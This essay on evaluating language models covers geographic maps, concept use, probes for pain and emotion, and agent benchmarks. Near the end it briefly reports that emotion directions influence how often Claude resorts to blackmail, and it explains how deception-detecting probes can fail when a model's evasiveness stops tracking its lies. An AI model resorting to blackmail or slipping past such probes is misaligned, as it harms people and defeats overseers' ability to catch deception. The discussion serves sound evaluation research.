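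Suppose people either know where western cities are or compare the states. Asking whether Reno is east or west of San Diego then separates the two groups, because anyone who compares the states wrongly answers "east". A model, however, could have memorised the answer for this pair and compare states for every other pair. It would answer this question correctly but wrongly place Reno northeast of Los Angeles.

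Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do much better, but a correct definition was clearly weaker evidence that these models could use a concept than it would be for a student.

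### Denying an ability that a model has

Some of those failures may have had other causes. A model that can't write a slant rhyme may have the concept but handle the sounds of words poorly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, what a system could do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given test. They think researchers are quick to question whether good performance shows competence, but much slower to question whether bad performance shows a lack of it.

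People had outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Hu and Frank found that models often looked better at grammar when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers asked them which sentence was better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model can't answer in the format a test requires, but the probabilities it gives to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

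Before concluding that a model has no geographic map, an evaluator should give it worked examples, accept answers in more than one format and allow written reasoning. Worked examples have led models to use layouts that they had built from a prompt but had not been using. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a solution because people would solve the problem differently. A model that locates towns by many small overlapping regions, without representing latitude or longitude, could still have a usable map.

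Extra help can teach an ability as well as reveal it, especially when the help is more training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats this distinction as essential for evaluating capabilities and offers a formal framework for it. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. For example, Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on their benchmark's training questions, about 2,000 for each task, and its score for picking the town furthest from a group rose by 56.5 points. The model may have already known roughly where the towns were and only needed to learn how to compare them, or the training may have taught it the positions of towns that came up again in the test. Excluding all the test towns from the training questions would help distinguish between these explanations.

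The same training lowered other scores. Qwen3-30B lost 17.1 points on deciding which of several places with the same name lies at given coordinates, a task most models did well on. Training to bring out one ability can hide another, so evaluators should rerun the whole test after any extra training.

### Equal scores, different reactions to change

Whether a model has a usable map matters most when conditions change. Two of the Manhattan models did equally well on ordinary routes, but when they were forced to take detours, one failed badly while the other did almost as well as before.

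Borders can change too. Suppose Nevada ceded Reno to California. The city wouldn't move, so it would still lie northwest of San Diego, but its residents would pay Californian taxes. A model that stores positions separately from borders could read one sentence about the change and answer correctly about both direction and taxes. A model that infers a city's direction from its state might also change its answer about the direction.

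Rewording a question can have the same effect as changing the facts it asks about. For example, an evaluator could ask in which of the two cities the sun sets first on the day of the equinox. A memorised answer to the textbook question doesn't help here. The sun sets first in San Diego, by about ten minutes, because it is further east.

### A scorecard with the errors sorted

A total score hides these differences and can also reflect behavior unrelated to the ability being tested. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), agents have to work out where they are from what they see. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km, compared with 70 km for human experts. But across all models, 45.7% of the attempts in the main test scored zero, mostly because the agent declined to answer or used up its 40 steps without answering. A low average on this benchmark may therefore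 reflect an agent's failure to answer more than a lack of geographic knowledge.

Here is an invented scorecard for two models that each answered 400 questions about directions between cities. In 100 of the questions, the regions suggest the wrong answer:

| Result | Model M | Model N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all 400 questions | 320 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
| Correct, 100 questions with misleading regions | 40 (40%) | 78 (78%) |
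| Correct, other 300 questions | 280 (93%) | 242 (81%) |
| Errors: no usable answer | 2 | 24 |
| Errors: wrong place of the same name | 4 | 6 |
| Errors: right for the regions, wrong for the cities | 56 | 10 |
| Errors: other | 18 | 40 |

The totals are equal only because a quarter of the questions have misleading regions. If half of a user's questions were like that, M would get 67% right and N 79%. If only a tenth were, M would get 88% and N 80%. Sorting the errors also helps in choosing a fix. If better formatting instructions got N to answer the 24 questions it left blank, and it did as well on them as on the rest, its total would rise to 85%. M's 56 regional errors would need a different fix, such as having it write out the coordinates first.

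Each part of the test needs enough questions to support such conclusions. With 100 questions, M's 40% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 50%, still clearly below N's 78%. Published comparisons are often less clear. Truong and colleagues report that adding coordinates to 66 map questions raised accuracy from 75.8% to 81.8%, a gain of only four correct answers.

### The bare model and the agent

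Evaluators also need to state which system they tested. A model that answers immediately, the same model after written reasoning, and an agent that can look things up may give three different answers about Reno. In *GeoBenchLLM* (2026), written reasoning let small Qwen3 models catch up with models of 20 to 120 billion weights, particularly on tasks that required reasoning. Tools can matter even more. In *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), the general-purpose model GPT-4o completed 49% of the spatial tasks. On the same tasks, an agent that called ready-made functions completed 86%, and an agent that wrote its own code completed 97%.

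An agent that looks up the coordinates of both cities and applies the formula for a compass heading will get the direction to Reno right, regardless of what its model has learned about Nevada. That is enough if the user only needs a correct answer, the tools will be available, and the request makes clear that a location needs checking. For a delivery company planning routes, a good test of the whole agent is more useful than probing the model.

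Tools are less likely to be enough when an agent has to notice mistakes in its own work. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 349 tasks based on questions that professional map analysts had asked online. The agents had 128 mapping tools, which were enough to solve every task. In runs from July 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fully solved 32.7% of the tasks. The researchers used Claude Fable 5, a frontier model at the time, to write the reference solutions, and excluded it from the test. Stronger models have come out since.

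Pothuri and colleagues point out that an analysis can finish without an error message and still be wrong. If two files use different coordinate systems, every distance calculated from them may be wrong. Someone who knows roughly where Houston is would notice if a result put it in the Gulf of Mexico, and a model with a usable map could make the same check. *GISAgentBench* doesn't test whether models do this, but it does classify their failures. The most common was leaving out a necessary operation (28.3% of failed runs), followed by doing the operations in the wrong order (18.4%). Better tools wouldn't fix either problem. In another 13.8%, every model failed the task in the same way, so the task itself may be at fault.

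A model's performance without tools also matters for applications that must work offline, respond very quickly or keep locations private, which Truong and colleagues mention. Even when a map tool is available, an agent uses it only if the model detects a need for it. A request for a three-day itinerary doesn't ask for any distances, so a model that wrongly treats two towns as close may never look them up. Such mistakes would probably be more common in some regions than others. On tasks that needed knowledge of real places, the models averaged 76% for North America and 60% for East Asia, while their accuracy on pure calculation hardly varied by region.

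### Probes for pain, emotion and deception

Researchers also use probes to look for states such as pain, where they have no reference like an atlas to check the results against. *World Properties without World Models* applies its static baseline to two such studies. In one, Tagliabue and colleagues found a direction in the activations of 25 models that separated sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", from sentences about fear, sadness or nothing in particular. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The static baseline, which averages the static vectors of the words in each sentence, reached 0.85 to 0.88, and a keyword count had reached 0.73.

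On a harder comparison, between pain and intense positive experiences, static vectors separated the two only weakly (0.66 to 0.71). The direction in the language models' activations did better, separating them in every model.

Whether the direction is specific to pain depends partly on how the researchers construct it. They first subtracted control sentences that included the ones about fear, which pushed the pain and fear directions apart and gave a cosine of only 0.12. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the cosine rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static vectors.

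The other study, by Sofroniew and colleagues, decoded characters' emotions from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The stories came from a prompt that banned the name of the emotion and its synonyms, but not the words that usually appear near them. The original stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a different model. Static vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the rest with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and identified the correct one for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with 8% for guessing.

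As Barenholtz says, these baselines don't show that the models lack such states. They also don't weaken the causal evidence. Both original studies report that the directions influence what models do, including how often Claude resorts to blackmail. As with maps, this influence is stronger evidence than decoding that the model uses the information, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

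Even a very accurate probe may respond to the wrong thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves this with two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N, where T is 1 if a property is present and 0 if not, and N is defined the same way for another property. Both scores rank every case where T = 1 above every case where T = 0, so both have a perfect AUC of 1, but s₂ also changes whenever N does.

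Klein trained probes on restaurant reviews to detect whether the writer liked the service. In the training data, opinions of the food matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on versions of the reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing the food opinion moved the service score between 54% and 83% of the way from one verdict to the other. A probe's accuracy didn't reliably indicate whether it was more affected than others. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when Klein balanced the training data.

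Researchers can often find a better probe by testing on cases where the two properties disagree, so Klein does not conclude that probes are invalid. In another of Klein's experiments, the usual choice of probe for telling surgeons from nurses moved 22% of the way when only the person's gender changed. Choosing a probe by its results on cases that went against the stereotype, from a set that included probes with gender information removed, cut this to 3% with almost no loss of accuracy.

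When a model lies, the information a probe reads may differ from the information that produces the lie. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) broke a true-or-false probe into smaller features and removed some of them from the model. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the model's behaviour in 6.1% of cases. When the selection took into account how active the features were, removing them changed its behaviour in 17.6% of cases.

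A correlate can still make a good detector. For flagging messages that describe pain, it doesn't matter whether the model has a concept of pain. Sometimes decodability is all an evaluator needs to test. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Decodability* that a company worried about privacy needs to know whether a speech model's activations reveal who is speaking, and a probe tests that directly.

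The correlation between evasiveness and deception may not last. Suppose 90% of deceptive answers in a test set are evasive and 90% of honest ones are not. A probe that detects only evasiveness will be right 90% of the time. If a new model is equally evasive when it lies and when it tells the truth, the probe will do no better than chance, and if the model is evasive mainly when it is honest, the probe will be wrong most of the time. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a related failure in probes that identify which capability a request calls for. Their accuracy fell to between 58% and 62% on requests with misleading cues. A deception detector needs regular testing on new examples, preferably from people trying to fool it.

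### What to test first, and what it costs

Cheap tests should come first, because a failure there can make the expensive ones unnecessary. The costs here are rough estimates, except for the token counts:

| Step | What to do | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. State the claim | Name the ability, the conditions of use and the system: bare model, model with reasoning, or agent | A few hours' work |
| 2. Run baselines | Predict the property from static embeddings, from spelling and from group membership alone | An ordinary computer, with no access to the model |
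| 3. Vary the questions | Use misleading and matched pairs, both orders and several wordings, with and without examples and reasoning | A few thousand short queries |
| 4. Change the facts | Close a road, move a border or add a town in the prompt | Similar, plus time to write and check the cases |
| 5. Test the probe | Hold out whole regions, and use cases where the property and its correlates disagree | Access to activations, and labels for the correlates |
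| 6. Compare errors | Measure error agreement between decoded and answered positions | About 12,000 queries for 500 places |
| 7. Intervene | Move one city and check many answers, with equal pushes along its correlates as a control | The ability to edit activations, and weeks of specialist work |
| 8. Test the agent | Use realistic tasks with checked outputs | 275,000 to 829,000 tokens per task in *GISAgentBench*, plus experts to check the answers |

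Shen and colleagues' method adds a useful check to step 5 with little extra work. They predict activations from several properties at once, then leave one out and measure how much more of the variation goes unexplained. For places, one would predict activations from country labels and coordinates together, then drop the coordinates. If the fit hardly worsened, the coordinates would add little beyond the labels. Like any probe, this method can't show what information the model uses.

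Cases in which only one property changes are harder to produce than they look. Klein had a language model rewrite 1,427 product reviews to add or remove negation without changing the opinion, and only 58% of the rewrites passed two further checks by language models.

Few evaluators need all eight steps. Someone who wants a detector can do steps 1, 2 and 5, then keep testing the detector in use. A company choosing an agent can do steps 1, 4 and 8, and should record cost separately from success. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (Diaz-Ireland, 2026) does this for nine models that all use the same 16 tools. Anyone who claims that a model has a usable world model needs steps 1 to 7. If static embeddings do as well as the activations in step 2, the decoding result is no evidence for that claim, but the model may still do well in steps 3 and 4.
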